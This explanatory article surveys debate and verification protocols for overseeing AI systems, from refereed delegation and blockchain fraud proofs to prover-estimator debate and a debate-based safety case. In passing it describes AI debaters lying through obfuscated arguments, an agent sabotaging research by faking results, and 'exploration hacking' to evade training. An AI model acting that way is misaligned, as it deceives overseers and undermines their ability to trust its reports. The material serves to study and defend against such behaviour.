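No general protocol can avoid this work if it guarantees that the chosen model's error rate is at most a fixed multiple of the better model's. Two models may disagree on only two inputs, and a system that can only run the models has to find one of those inputs by trial and error. Prior knowledge can make the search feasible. If each model uses only ten of the hundred binary digits, and everybody knows which ten, the disagreements depend on at most twenty digits, which have about a million combinations.

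### Two servers and a weak referee

A challenger with ordinary computing power can find an error if it can run the same program as the claimant. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) uses this idea to protect cloud computing customers. A client with a weak computer gives the same program to several servers. If two return different results, the client referees by looking for a step where their runs diverge.

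Suppose the program adds up sixteen receipts, and one server reports £412 and the other £421. The client asks for the running total after eight receipts, and both servers answer £200, so the dispute must lie in the second half. After twelve receipts, their totals are £305 and £314. After ten, both are £251, and after eleven they are £280 and £289. The client looks up the eleventh receipt, which is for £29, and so knows that the second server is wrong.

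That took four questions for sixteen steps. The full state of a program can be far too large to send each time, so the servers instead send a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole state. Finding a different state with the same hash is infeasible, so a server that has sent a hash can't later claim that memory held something else.

The servers can find the error without guessing. The honest server has run the whole program, so its record contains the right answer at every point, and comparing the two records shows which half to search next. Because the servers agree at the start and disagree at the end, there is a step before which they agree and after which they don't, however long the liar keeps giving correct figures.

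The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a working prototype for Windows programs and reports tests of it on live cloud servers. According to Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, one of the 2013 protocols is now in commercial use.

The client has to pay at least two servers to do the same work, and at least one of them has to be honest. If they all lie, the client will catch all but one of them and accept the remaining server's wrong result.

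### Neural networks and blockchains

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. Two companies train the same network on the same data and save its state at, say, twenty points during training. If their final networks differ, the referee finds the first saved state that differs. The companies rerun only the training between that state and the previous one, with twenty new saves, and repeat this until they narrow the dispute to a single training step. The reruns add less than 6% to the work. The referee then finds the first operation in that step where the companies' results differ, such as a matrix multiplication, and redoes it. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

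Rounding caused a problem that the original method didn't have. Computers round after every addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest companies can therefore get different results. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order. It made training a language model with a billion parameters take 67% longer on one modern chip and 374% longer on a weaker one. They estimate that refereed delegation takes less than ten times as much computation in total as running the program once. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much.

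*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tolerates small differences instead of eliminating them. A provider runs a network and posts the result, which becomes final unless somebody disputes it before a deadline. In a dispute, the provider splits the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is off by more than the tolerance, thereby accepting all the earlier parts as stipulated subclaims. This repeats until one operation is left, and a calculation or a committee vote settles the dispute.

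This is very close to recursive debate, and the challenger knows what to dispute because it has rerun the network. Yao and colleagues assume that challengers have about as much computing power as providers. The tolerance for rounding errors can also let a false result pass. When Yao and colleagues allowed the largest rounding errors possible in theory, up to 2.4% of their attacks on a language model succeeded. With tighter limits based on errors measured on real chips, none did.

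Refereed delegation also became the basis of "optimistic rollups", which process transactions away from a main blockchain and post results that stand unless somebody disputes them. *opML* (2024) describes a similar system for machine-learning results that uses the same search by halving. Arbitrum, one such rollup, has used a new dispute protocol on the Ethereum blockchain since February 2025. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), challengers have a week, and an honest party never needs to post more than about 60 messages. An attacker could try to outbid the honest party for space on the blockchain until the week ends. A challenger that knows exactly where the error is can still lose if it can't get its objection recorded in time.

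All these systems check whether an agreed program ran correctly, which is a much narrower question than those AI debate is meant to answer. If a neural network gives bad legal advice, two honest servers running it will return the same advice, and the client will see nothing to dispute.

### Writing out the whole argument

Judging the advice itself requires some steps to be human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for this in doubly-efficient debate, which includes the protocol where the claimant writes a transcript of every step and the challenger points to one line. The "program" can be a set of plain-language instructions, such as the plan for the caffeine review, and some of its steps can depend on what a person would say.

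An honest challenger can provably win if the claimant's transcript ends in a wrong answer. It carries out the instructions itself to get a correct transcript, then points to the first line where the two differ. Every line above that one is correct, so the disputed line can't follow from them, and the judge will see this. If the claimant's transcript is correct, it has no such line, and a dishonest challenger loses whichever line it points to.

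The theorem gives the resources needed in terms of the number of steps *T*, the memory *S* that the program uses, and the length *l* of one question to a person. The table compares the full transcript with the version in which the debaters repeatedly halve the computation. Constant factors are left out.

| Protocol | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
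| Repeated halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | a fixed number |
| Full transcript | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | a fixed number |

The debaters' time includes a factor of log *T* because Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow about log *T* bits for tracking the program's place in memory. "Doubly-efficient" means both the honest debaters and the judge must be fast.

The same protocol works when the claimant has to find a solution, such as a plan, and then argue for it. The challenger only has to check the argument line by line and doesn't need a better plan. The theorem counts the work of this checking but not the work of finding the plan.

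A full transcript also prevents the obfuscated argument about factors, because the claimant has to write out a division for every candidate instead of just asserting that an interval contains no factor. For a 617-digit number, that would take about 10<sup>308</sup> lines.

The proof assumes that the challenger can predict what a person would say at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. Suppose a transcript contains a million human judgements, one of them wrong, and the challenger mispredicts one judgement in a thousand. It will then see about a thousand apparent errors, only one of them real. Unless it can tell which of its predictions are unreliable, it will have to choose among them almost at random.

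### Could the judge do without a challenger?

For ordinary programs, a single untrusted system can prove to a much weaker computer that it ran the program correctly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why this fails in general once the program consults people. If the result depends on every one of a million human answers, a judge with no guidance has to check them all. A challenger solves this problem by telling the judge which answers to check.

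But Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having such a challenger. The two systems must be equally able and have the right incentives to debate, and one of them must be truthful. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the need for equal ability with Robert Moses, the New York official who gained enormous power by placing a few key phrases in laws that legislators passed without understanding them. To catch a system that drafts laws as cunningly as Moses did, the challenger would have to be just as good at it.

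Chen and colleagues show that the judge needs only one system if the program is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. If that share is 1%, a liar has to falsify more than one answer in a hundred to change the result, and 300 random checks will expose at least one false answer about 95% of the time. The liar could also misreport which questions the program asked, so much of the protocol deals with that. They suggest making programs robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This makes the computation several times longer, but the judge still checks only a small sample.

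### Steps that only an AI can check

The main weakness of full transcripts is their length. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held principle, one kind of computer can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If people and AI systems both count as computers, a person could in principle redo anything an AI system does in steps a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the polynomial could be something like *n*<sup>100</sup>, in which case ten steps for the system become 10<sup>100</sup> for the person. A transcript could also be too long if the system uses a rule of thumb learned in training, because justifying the rule to a person could mean going back through all the training data.

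The post models this with two oracles, which in complexity theory are black boxes that answer a question in a single step. *H* stands for human judgement and *D* for what a debating system can answer at once. Both can return "yes", "no" or "don't know". *D* can answer everything that *H* can, and might also recognise a tumour on a scan when *H* returns "don't know". The post also assumes that for every question there is a longer program that reaches *D*'s answer by consulting only *H*.

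Recursion is meant to save the claimant from writing out all these longer programs, because the claimant expands only the line that the challenger disputes. With *k* levels and *t* lines per expansion, the claimant writes about *kt* lines instead of *t*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Obfuscated arguments are still possible in this model because *D* can return "don't know". The claimant can write "yes" or "no" beside those questions anyway, as the liar does with the intervals in the factoring example. The challenger has the same *D*, so it has no correct transcript to compare with the claimant's.

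### Planting a question

The post's remedy is to let the challenger expose a bluff by planting a question whose answer it already knows, such as one about the product of two primes that it multiplied itself. The debate then has these extra rules:

1. Instead of disputing a line, the challenger may put a planted question to a fresh copy of the claimant, which has seen nothing of the debate.
2. If the copy claims to know the answer, the challenger may move the debate to the planted question, and can win there if the copy's answer is wrong.
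3. If the copy says "I don't know", the challenger has to go back and dispute a line of the original transcript.

The test works only if the claimant can't tell a planted question from a genuine one. If the challenger's numbers were slightly unusual, the copy could say "I don't know" to the planted questions and bluff on the genuine ones.

The reader's objection that the copy could always say "I don't know" is hard to answer by changing the rules. Under the third rule, the challenger would then have to go back to picking a subclaim blindly. Penalizing the answer would also hurt honest claimants, because a claimant may know the factors of the original number only because it built that number, and have no idea how to factor the challenger's number.

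### A question that nobody can plant

Some problems also rule out the first step, because the challenger can't make up a question together with its answer. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, like those that produce the fingerprints in refereed delegation. The task is to find a string that, when combined with a given text, produces a fingerprint of a fixed form, such as all zeros. Anyone can quickly check a proposed string, but to plant a question, the challenger would need a matching text and string, and finding even one such pair is infeasible.

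A small change to the problem makes planting easy. Suppose the question specifies both the text and the fingerprint that the string has to produce. The challenger can then choose a text and a string at random, compute their fingerprint, and announce it as the target. The target looks random to anyone who hasn't seen the string. The post suggests that planting is easy in this version because the challenger can choose the output after choosing the answer.

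One way to guarantee this freedom would be to require every type of question to come up about as often as its opposite. The challenger could then pick a map and a route across it at random. If the route is at most ten miles long, the challenger asks whether a route of at most ten miles exists. Otherwise, it asks whether a longer one exists. Either way, the route it already has proves that the answer is yes.

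But the post rejects this requirement as unreasonable. A computer can easily find a short route, while no efficient method is known for finding a long one that never visits the same place twice. Debaters who can answer every question of the first kind would also have to answer questions of the second kind, and an honest claimant would fail at those.

The hash example shows that planting can't work for every problem. It doesn't show that a debate about an ordinary question would ever break down into subclaims of this kind, and the post includes a request for a natural example. Prover-estimator debate, a later approach by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doesn't use planted questions.

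## Can the claimant be made to choose instead?

A challenger who knows that an argument has a flaw, but not where, has to guess which subclaim to dispute and will usually lose. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in June 2025, the challenger (the "estimator") instead gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The claimant (the "prover") must then choose a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

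*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post about the protocol, compares an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably can't find one either. In ordinary recursive debate, the reviewer would have to name a faulty line. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can say that each line has a small chance of being wrong, and the programmer gets no reward without a better estimate.

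### The rounds and the payoffs

A debate runs like this:

1. The claimant answers the question with yes or no. The challenger states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. If the draw matches the claimant's answer, the claimant gets a small opening reward.
3. The claimant says whether the challenger's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
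4. The challenger gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and a random draw turns each one into a yes or a no. The challenger sees the earlier draws and can take them into account.
5. The combination rule turns the drawn answers into an answer to the claim, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the claimant said "too low", it receives this number minus the challenger's probability for the claim. If it said "too high", it receives the probability minus the number. If it said "about right", it receives nothing.
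6. The claimant picks one of the subclaims. The debate returns to step 3 with that subclaim and the probability the challenger gave it.
7. At a leaf, the judge's answer takes the place of the drawn one, and the debate ends.

The debate is zero-sum between the claimant and the challenger. A fresh copy of the claimant that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the leaf, so the claimant can't tailor the evidence to the path the debate took.

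Step 5 tests whether the challenger is consistent. Suppose it says a footbridge has a 90% chance of being safe, but then gives probabilities for the deck and foundations that imply only a 40% chance that both are sound. On average, a claimant who said 90% was too high gains 0.5, and one who said it was too low loses 0.5. So the claimant gains from an inconsistency only by correctly predicting its direction.

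### Why the rewards grow

Each round multiplies its payoffs by a larger number than the round before. Without this, a challenger could tell a large lie at the start and make it almost disappear by the end.

Suppose an honest claimant says that most of 90 papers support a statistical assumption, and 60 of them do. A lying challenger puts the probability of this claim at 20%, which is 80 percentage points too low. Honest probabilities for the individual papers would contradict that figure, so the challenger spreads the lie across the papers. It gives an 80% chance that a random 15 of the 60 don't support the assumption, which would leave 45, one short of a majority. By the challenger's figures, each of the 60 papers then has an 80% chance of supporting the assumption, which is only 20 points too low.

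The claimant picks one of these papers and says that 80% is too low. If the argument about that paper has the same margins, the challenger can spread the lie again and be only 5 points off at the leaf. The judge finds that the leaf subclaim, which the challenger put at 95%, is true, and the challenger loses 0.05. If every round had the same weight, the challenger would have gained 0.8 from the opening lie and lost almost nothing.

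The protocol prevents this by making each payoff four times as large as the one before. The challenger can also give up the lie earlier by switching to honest probabilities, but this costs the same:

| Where the lie comes out | Size of the error | Weight | Cost to the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| first split | 0.80 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| second split | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| judge's ruling | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

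The opening reward has a weight of 1/64, so the lie gained the challenger only 0.0125. The challenger lost at least 0.0375 overall, so it would have done better to tell the truth.

### Stability

The weights grow by a factor of four because the argument about the papers has a stability of 4. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability of its conclusion is off by at most ρε whenever the probability of each subclaim is off by at most some small amount ε. Here ρ is 4 because an error of 80 points in the conclusion requires an error of at least 20 points about some paper.

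Li and colleagues contrast majority votes with claims that are true only if every part is true. Such claims are much less stable. If a contract is lawful only when all 40 of its clauses are, a challenger can say that exactly one clause is unlawful and that each is equally likely to be the one. If the contract is in fact lawful, the challenger's probability for each clause is off by only 1/40, but its probability for the whole contract is off by 1, so ρ is 40.

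Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same calculation works in general. Suppose the challenger's probability for the current claim is off by *e*, and its largest error on a subclaim is *e*′. With stability ρ, the challenger can hide at most ρ*e*′ of its error in the subclaims, so it loses at least (*e* − ρ*e*′) times the round's weight. The next round has ρ times the weight, so the challenger loses just as much there for the error it hid. With *d* levels of splitting, an honest claimant can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

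The main theorem was wrong under the original definition of stability. That definition covered only challengers whose estimates were all nearly right even after accounting for the earlier draws, and it required errors to shrink at every level. The definition above, from the July 2026 version, also covers coordinated errors, such as making a random 15 papers fail together, and lets errors grow by a factor of ρ.

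The argument for requiring stability is that human judgements are imprecise, so a conclusion that flips when one of them shifts slightly isn't reliable anyway. Scientists who combine many studies often check for this by leaving out one study at a time and seeing how much the result changes.

### One bad clause that nobody can find

Now suppose the claimant is the liar. It says that the 40-clause contract is lawful, but both debaters know that exactly one clause is unlawful, though not which. The challenger says that the contract has no chance of being lawful and that each clause has a 1 in 40 chance of being the unlawful one. It can adjust each probability to the earlier draws so that exactly one clause always comes out unlawful. Its answers are then consistent, and the claimant gains nothing from step 5.

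The claimant still has to pick a clause and dispute the challenger's figure of 97.5%. The clause is probably lawful, so the claimant says "too low". The claimant then gains 1/40 if the clause is lawful and loses 39/40 if it isn't, which averages out to zero.

The claimant can hide the flaw again by splitting the chosen clause into 40 subclaims, exactly one of which is false if the clause is unlawful. The challenger gives each subclaim a 1 in 1,600 chance of being false. With *q* subclaims per split, the claimant's maximum gain from a true subclaim has fallen from 1/*q* to 1/*q*². The growing weights don't help the claimant, because its average gain is still zero.

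Here the claimant has to locate an error, so it gains nothing from an argument that neither side can check. In effect, a flaw that nobody can locate counts against the claimant. But the challenger has to back its suspicion with consistent numbers, and if the argument is stable, an honest claimant can show that those numbers are wrong.

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the claimant knows where the flaw is and the challenger doesn't. In the contract example, such a claimant could pick the unlawful clause, say that 97.5% is too high, and collect 0.975 for exposing a flaw in its own argument, so it would gain from planting flaws. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. He thought that if the challenger can also see the claimant's reasoning, the claimant shouldn't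 be able to hide anything from it. This argument fails if the claimant is stronger than the challenger or very different from it. Any guarantee of this kind therefore needs some condition that the challenger knows what the claimant knows.

### How the challenger finds its probabilities

Most arguments don't have one flaw that is equally likely to be anywhere. In general, the challenger needs probabilities that the claimant can't tell from the truth, meaning that, on average over the questions, no test the claimant can run distinguishes the correct answers from answers sampled from those probabilities. The probabilities may be wrong about particular subclaims, as long as the claimant can't exploit the errors.

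The proof constructs them by repeated correction. The challenger starts by treating every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely. If the claimant can gain from this, perhaps by saying "too low" about every clause that deals with payment dates, the challenger raises its probabilities for those clauses. It then looks for other ways the claimant could gain and corrects those too. A standard result about this kind of learning limits how many corrections it needs. The final challenger consults the claimant's strategy many times, so it uses a limited multiple of the claimant's compute.

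But nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction uses the correct answers, which may take exponential computation to find. The proof shows that a good challenger of limited size exists, but training would have to find it another way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the protocol, and the models ended up with degenerate strategies.

### What the theorems guarantee

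The soundness theorem says that for every strategy the claimant might use, some challenger keeps the claimant's average reward to at most

P(correct)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

Here P(correct) is the share of questions that the claimant answers correctly, and η is a margin that the challenger can shrink by using more computation. Halving η takes about four times as much computation. Soundness does not require the argument to be stable or the subclaims to be answerable by anybody, so a lying claimant can't escape by making the argument worse.

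The computation the challenger needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, because the challenger must represent a probability for every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, 40 have about a trillion, and the 90 papers have about 10<sup>27</sup>. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the number of subclaims stays fixed as questions get longer. This assumption is awkward because large votes are a natural way to make arguments stable.

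Smaller votes can still help. If six of nine papers support a claim, two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 3. A debate with five levels of such votes has 59,049 leaves, and the honest claimant can expect a reward of at least 1/729. With blind picks, the advantage of honesty could be as small as 1/59,049, and developers would need far more debates to detect it.

In the theorem, the reward for honesty is about 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, while the full argument can have *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps for some fixed *c*. To separate honest claimants from liars, η has to be smaller than 1/*n*, and the bound on the challenger's work is then roughly *n*³. So the bound guarantees less work than writing out the full argument only when *c* is greater than 3. The work actually needed might be less than the bound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues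 leave open how far it can be reduced.

Completeness has two conditions:

- The claimant can correctly answer every subclaim that it uses.
- The argument is stable at every split.

If both hold for nearly all questions, an honest claimant gets close to its full reward on nearly all of them, even against a challenger with unlimited computing power. In the soundness theorem, by contrast, the challenger has more computing power than the claimant.

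Together, the theorems imply that a claimant answers nearly every question correctly if it plays as well as possible against a challenger who responds as well as possible. This pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other then responds to it. To imitate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the challenger several times for each update of the claimant. Developers could also check the claimant's average reward. If it stays below the level an honest claimant would reach, either training has failed or the questions don't have suitable arguments.

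Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses. First, soundness holds only on average over questions, so the challenger may have no good reply to a particular lie, and a claimant who lies about 1% of the questions loses only about 1% of an already small reward. Second, the challenger's best strategy depends on the claimant's, possibly in a complicated way, so a challenger that has learned to beat one liar may lose to another. Their own protocol gives the choice back to the challenger.

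### Independent evidence

Many natural arguments aren't stable, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a way to create stability. The claimant collects several independent pieces of evidence on the same point and takes the majority verdict, instead of relying on one human judgement. The method is based on John von Neumann's work in the 1950s on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

Suppose three engineers inspect a bridge's foundations, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they all rely on the same survey and are always wrong together, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as one engineer alone.

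The theorem requires much more evidence than this. Each judgement needs a number of independent pieces of evidence that grows exponentially with the depth of the debate. Each piece must be almost certain to point to the right answer, although weaker pieces, right perhaps two times in three, also work if there are more of them.

Asking the judges more questions can't establish that the evidence is independent. Somebody has to know how the evidence came about, for example that all three engineers used one survey. Independence also matters for safety. In general, an unstable argument only means that an honest claimant loses its reward. But if developers replace a judgement with a vote and the evidence isn't independent, the new question may have a different answer from the original, and the protocol will reward the claimant for answering the new one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how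 a human judge could check for independence in general.

### Does this solve obfuscation?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. In particular, she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano.

Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked why this wasn't a large update if the problem now affected only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. Prover-estimator debate accepts only those long honest arguments that are stable.

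Barnes also objected that the stability condition, as originally defined, rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition admits such proofs, but an honest claimant is guaranteed very little reward for a long one. If the claimant repeatedly halves a proof of 1,024 steps, ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels and the guaranteed reward is 1/2,048, which is no better than searching blindly for a flaw. The problem is much smaller for a proof with ten steps, which fits Barnes's remark that an argument can make up for a lack of stability by being compact.

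So the short proof that a primality test is reliable could probably still earn a useful reward. Even if every step were right, a long chain of calculations about the forces on an iceberg could earn one only if the claimant found several independent ways to support it. Barnes acknowledged that the debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

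There may be no such evidence for some knowledge. Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a system learns to translate without seeing example translations. It may translate a sentence correctly and still have no compact argument that would convince a person who doesn't speak the language. Pfau proposed testing a milder case, in which the debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem, and they can see the proof but the judge can't. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like there.

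Irving agreed with Barnes's main comment, and the post itself says that the protocol "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". He added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped to run more debates with people. Barnes had also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The title has not changed, but the abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

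In reply to another reader, Irving stressed that the claimant must be able to answer its own subclaims. Without this condition, a claimant could make almost any argument stable with an algebraic encoding, which rewrites a problem so that a single error shows up in a large share of the possible checks. This would produce plenty of evidence, but the evidence would be answers the claimant could not feasibly compute.

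Charlie Steiner, another commenter, raised a problem with letting the claimant both write the subclaims and choose among them. Suppose judges tend to disbelieve anything that sounds gloomy. They might accept "the foundations will hold" and reject "the foundations will crack under heavy loads" even when the second claim is true. The claimant can word its subclaims to bring out such contradictions. The challenger must then either disagree with the judge or contradict itself, and loses points either way. Irving accepted that systematic human errors could defeat the method. A faster way to find people's answer doesn't help if they would get it wrong even after examining every branch of the argument.

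### A safety case built on the protocol

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use such a protocol. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends out a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger the sketch considers is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

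The argument has four parts: (1) debate training has taught the agent to play the game well, (2) playing well means giving mostly correct answers, (3) the agent keeps giving them because training continues during use, and (4) the setting can tolerate a few errors. The first two depend on the debate protocol. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, but they expected the argument's structure to work with other protocols.

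For the first part, the developer has to prove that there are good players that don't need unrealistic amounts of computation. The soundness theorem comes close to this, since it limits how much computation the challenger needs relative to the claimant. But the developer also has to show that training finds these players. Buhl and colleagues had no reliable way to rule out "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

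The second part compares the debate with an imaginary one that follows every branch of the argument and has people judge every leaf. The real debate has to give nearly the same answers as this exhaustive one. If obfuscated arguments could win, the answers would differ, because the exhaustive debate would reach the hidden flaw and the real one would miss it. Since training only approximates perfect play, small errors in the probabilities must also not change the answers. This is the stability assumption again. Buhl and colleagues left the box for evidence of stability blank in the diagram of the safety case.

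They argue that this gap affects usefulness more than safety, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. The theorems support a weaker version of this claim. They show that lying brings no advantage on average and that a low average reward is a warning sign, but they don't show how to recognise individual unstable questions. A developer with a thousand research questions could learn from the rewards that something was wrong with the batch and still not know which answers to discard.

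Buhl and colleagues also note in the sketch that, without cross-examination, prover-estimator debate has no defence against a claimant who changes the meaning of a word between subclaims. They write that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

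## Can the opponent choose well without knowing where the flaw is?

Prover-estimator debate has the claimant pick the subclaim, because a challenger who can't find the flaw usually picks badly. In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave the choice back to the challenger. Their challenger uses the structure of the argument to work out how often to pick each subclaim, then picks at random with those odds, without looking for the flaw. It can also win outright by showing that too small a number of errors would be enough to overturn the argument.

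Both moves depend on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong subclaims can overturn a conclusion. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

### The rules

Before the debate, both sides agree on a combination rule, a number of levels *d* and a limit on ρ. The debate then runs like this:

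1. The claimant answers the question.
2. The claimant splits the claim into subclaims and asserts an answer to each. If these don't combine into the claimant's answer, the claimant loses.
3. The challenger computes ρ for the split. If it is over the limit, the claimant loses.
4. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, using the computed odds. That subclaim becomes the next claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
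5. After *d* levels, the judge rules on the leaf. The claimant wins if the judge agrees with the claimant's answer to it.

Under step 3, the claimant can lose even if the claim and every subclaim are true.

### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if at least 50 of 99 published papers support it, and the claimant names 66 that supposedly do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers support it, so the claimant is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who hasn't read any of the papers can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false assertion. The challenger ignores the other 33 because the claimant already says they don't support the assumption, so correcting a mistake about one of them would only add support.

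If the claimant says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a random pick may succeed only one time in 50. The chance of catching a false claim depends on the margin:

| Supporting papers, according to the claimant | Fewest false assertions if the claim is false | Lowest chance of picking one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

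With a limit of 4, the claimant has to say that at least 66 papers support the assumption. Suppose only 49 do. A claimant who says 50 tells only one lie but loses at step 3. Passing step 3 means saying at least 66, which takes at least 17 lies, and the challenger has to pick only one of them. The limit on ρ therefore works by forcing a dishonest claimant to lie often enough for a random pick to find a lie.

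The same limit hurts an honest claimant whose claim is true by a thin margin. If 55 papers support the assumption, the claim is true, but an honest claimant still loses.

### How the challenger computes the odds

In a majority vote, every supporting paper matters equally, so the opponent can pick one uniformly at random. Under other rules, some subclaims matter more than others.

Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing the claimant's answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse the conclusion. The challenger gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> by solving a linear program, which is a standard kind of optimization problem:

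- No weight may be negative.
- The weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1.
- The total of all the weights must be as small as possible.

The smallest possible total is ρ, and the challenger picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*<sub>*i*</sub>/ρ.

These odds work because the wrong answers behind a false claim always form a sensitive block. Reversing them would make every answer correct and so reverse the claimant's false conclusion. The challenger doesn't know which sensitive block this is, but each one has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the challenger picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

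For example, suppose a bridge counts as safe if the load calculation is right and at least two of three inspectors were right to pass it. The claimant asserts all four subclaims. An error in the calculation would overturn the conclusion by itself, so the calculation needs a weight of 1. Errors about any two inspectors would also overturn it, so each inspector needs a weight of ½. The weights add up to ρ = 2.5, so the challenger picks the calculation 40% of the time and each inspector 20% of the time. If the claimant is wrong about the bridge, the challenger has at least a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim. If it picked evenly among the four, it would find a faulty calculation only 25% of the time.

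Chen and colleagues, whose protocol has only one AI system, use even odds of this kind to spot-check human answers. Li and colleagues point out that this is the special case of their condition where every subclaim has the same weight.

Li and colleagues define ρ through a second linear program, the dual of the first, which has the same optimal value. It assigns weights to the sensitive blocks instead of the subclaims. It maximizes the total weight of all the blocks, subject to the constraint that the blocks containing any given subclaim have a total weight of at most 1.

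The second program describes how best to hide a lie. In the bridge example, a liar could falsify the calculation 40% of the time and each of the three possible pairs of inspector subclaims 20% of the time. Each of the four subclaims would then be false 40% of the time, so an opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is could not pick a false subclaim more than 40% of the time.

Checking items with computed probabilities is older than AI debate. In Scott Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* (2008), a verifier tests whether an unknown string of bits matches a known one by looking at each bit with a fixed probability and rejecting the string if it finds a mismatch. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan's *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013) shows how to get those probabilities from weights like the ones above. With 66 papers, the verifier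 would look at each one with probability 1/17, or about four papers on average, and would find at least one of 17 lies 64% of the time. In a recursive debate, each pick has to go through further rounds, so Li and colleagues' challenger picks just one subclaim at each level.

### When all the parts must be true

If a claim requires all *q* of its subclaims to be true, any one false subclaim overturns it. Each subclaim then needs a weight of 1, so ρ is *q* and the challenger picks each subclaim with probability 1/*q*, as a challenger with no information would.

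The original argument for recursive debate used claims of this kind, such as the claim that both halves of a computation are correct. For these claims, the new protocol does no better than guessing.

A claimant could still get the 40-clause contract, which has a ρ of 40, past a limit of 4 by grouping the clauses, since three levels of splits into at most four parts are enough to reach single clauses. But the challenger would find one bad clause only about once in 40 debates, and checking all 40 clauses would take less work.

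However, ρ depends on the claimant's answers as well as on the rule. If the claimant says that the contract is *unlawful* because of clause 7, only the answer about clause 7 matters, so ρ is 1 and the challenger always disputes that answer.

### Three levels and 300 debates

Over several levels, the chances multiply. Suppose the claimant is defending a false claim. If the split fails one of the checks, the claimant loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, which the claimant then has to defend at the next level. After *d* levels, the claimant has lost with probability at least

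1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is 1 in 64. A liar might therefore win 63 of 64 debates, so a single win is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Repeating the debate with fresh random picks and rejecting the answer if the claimant ever loses makes the test stronger. A wrong answer then survives *n* debates with probability at most (63/64)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 1% at 293 debates. By comparison, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves if every split has 99 subclaims.

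The saving grows with the depth of the tree. With six levels, the guaranteed chance is 1 in 4,096. Reaching 99% takes about 19,000 debates, but the tree has about 940 billion leaves.

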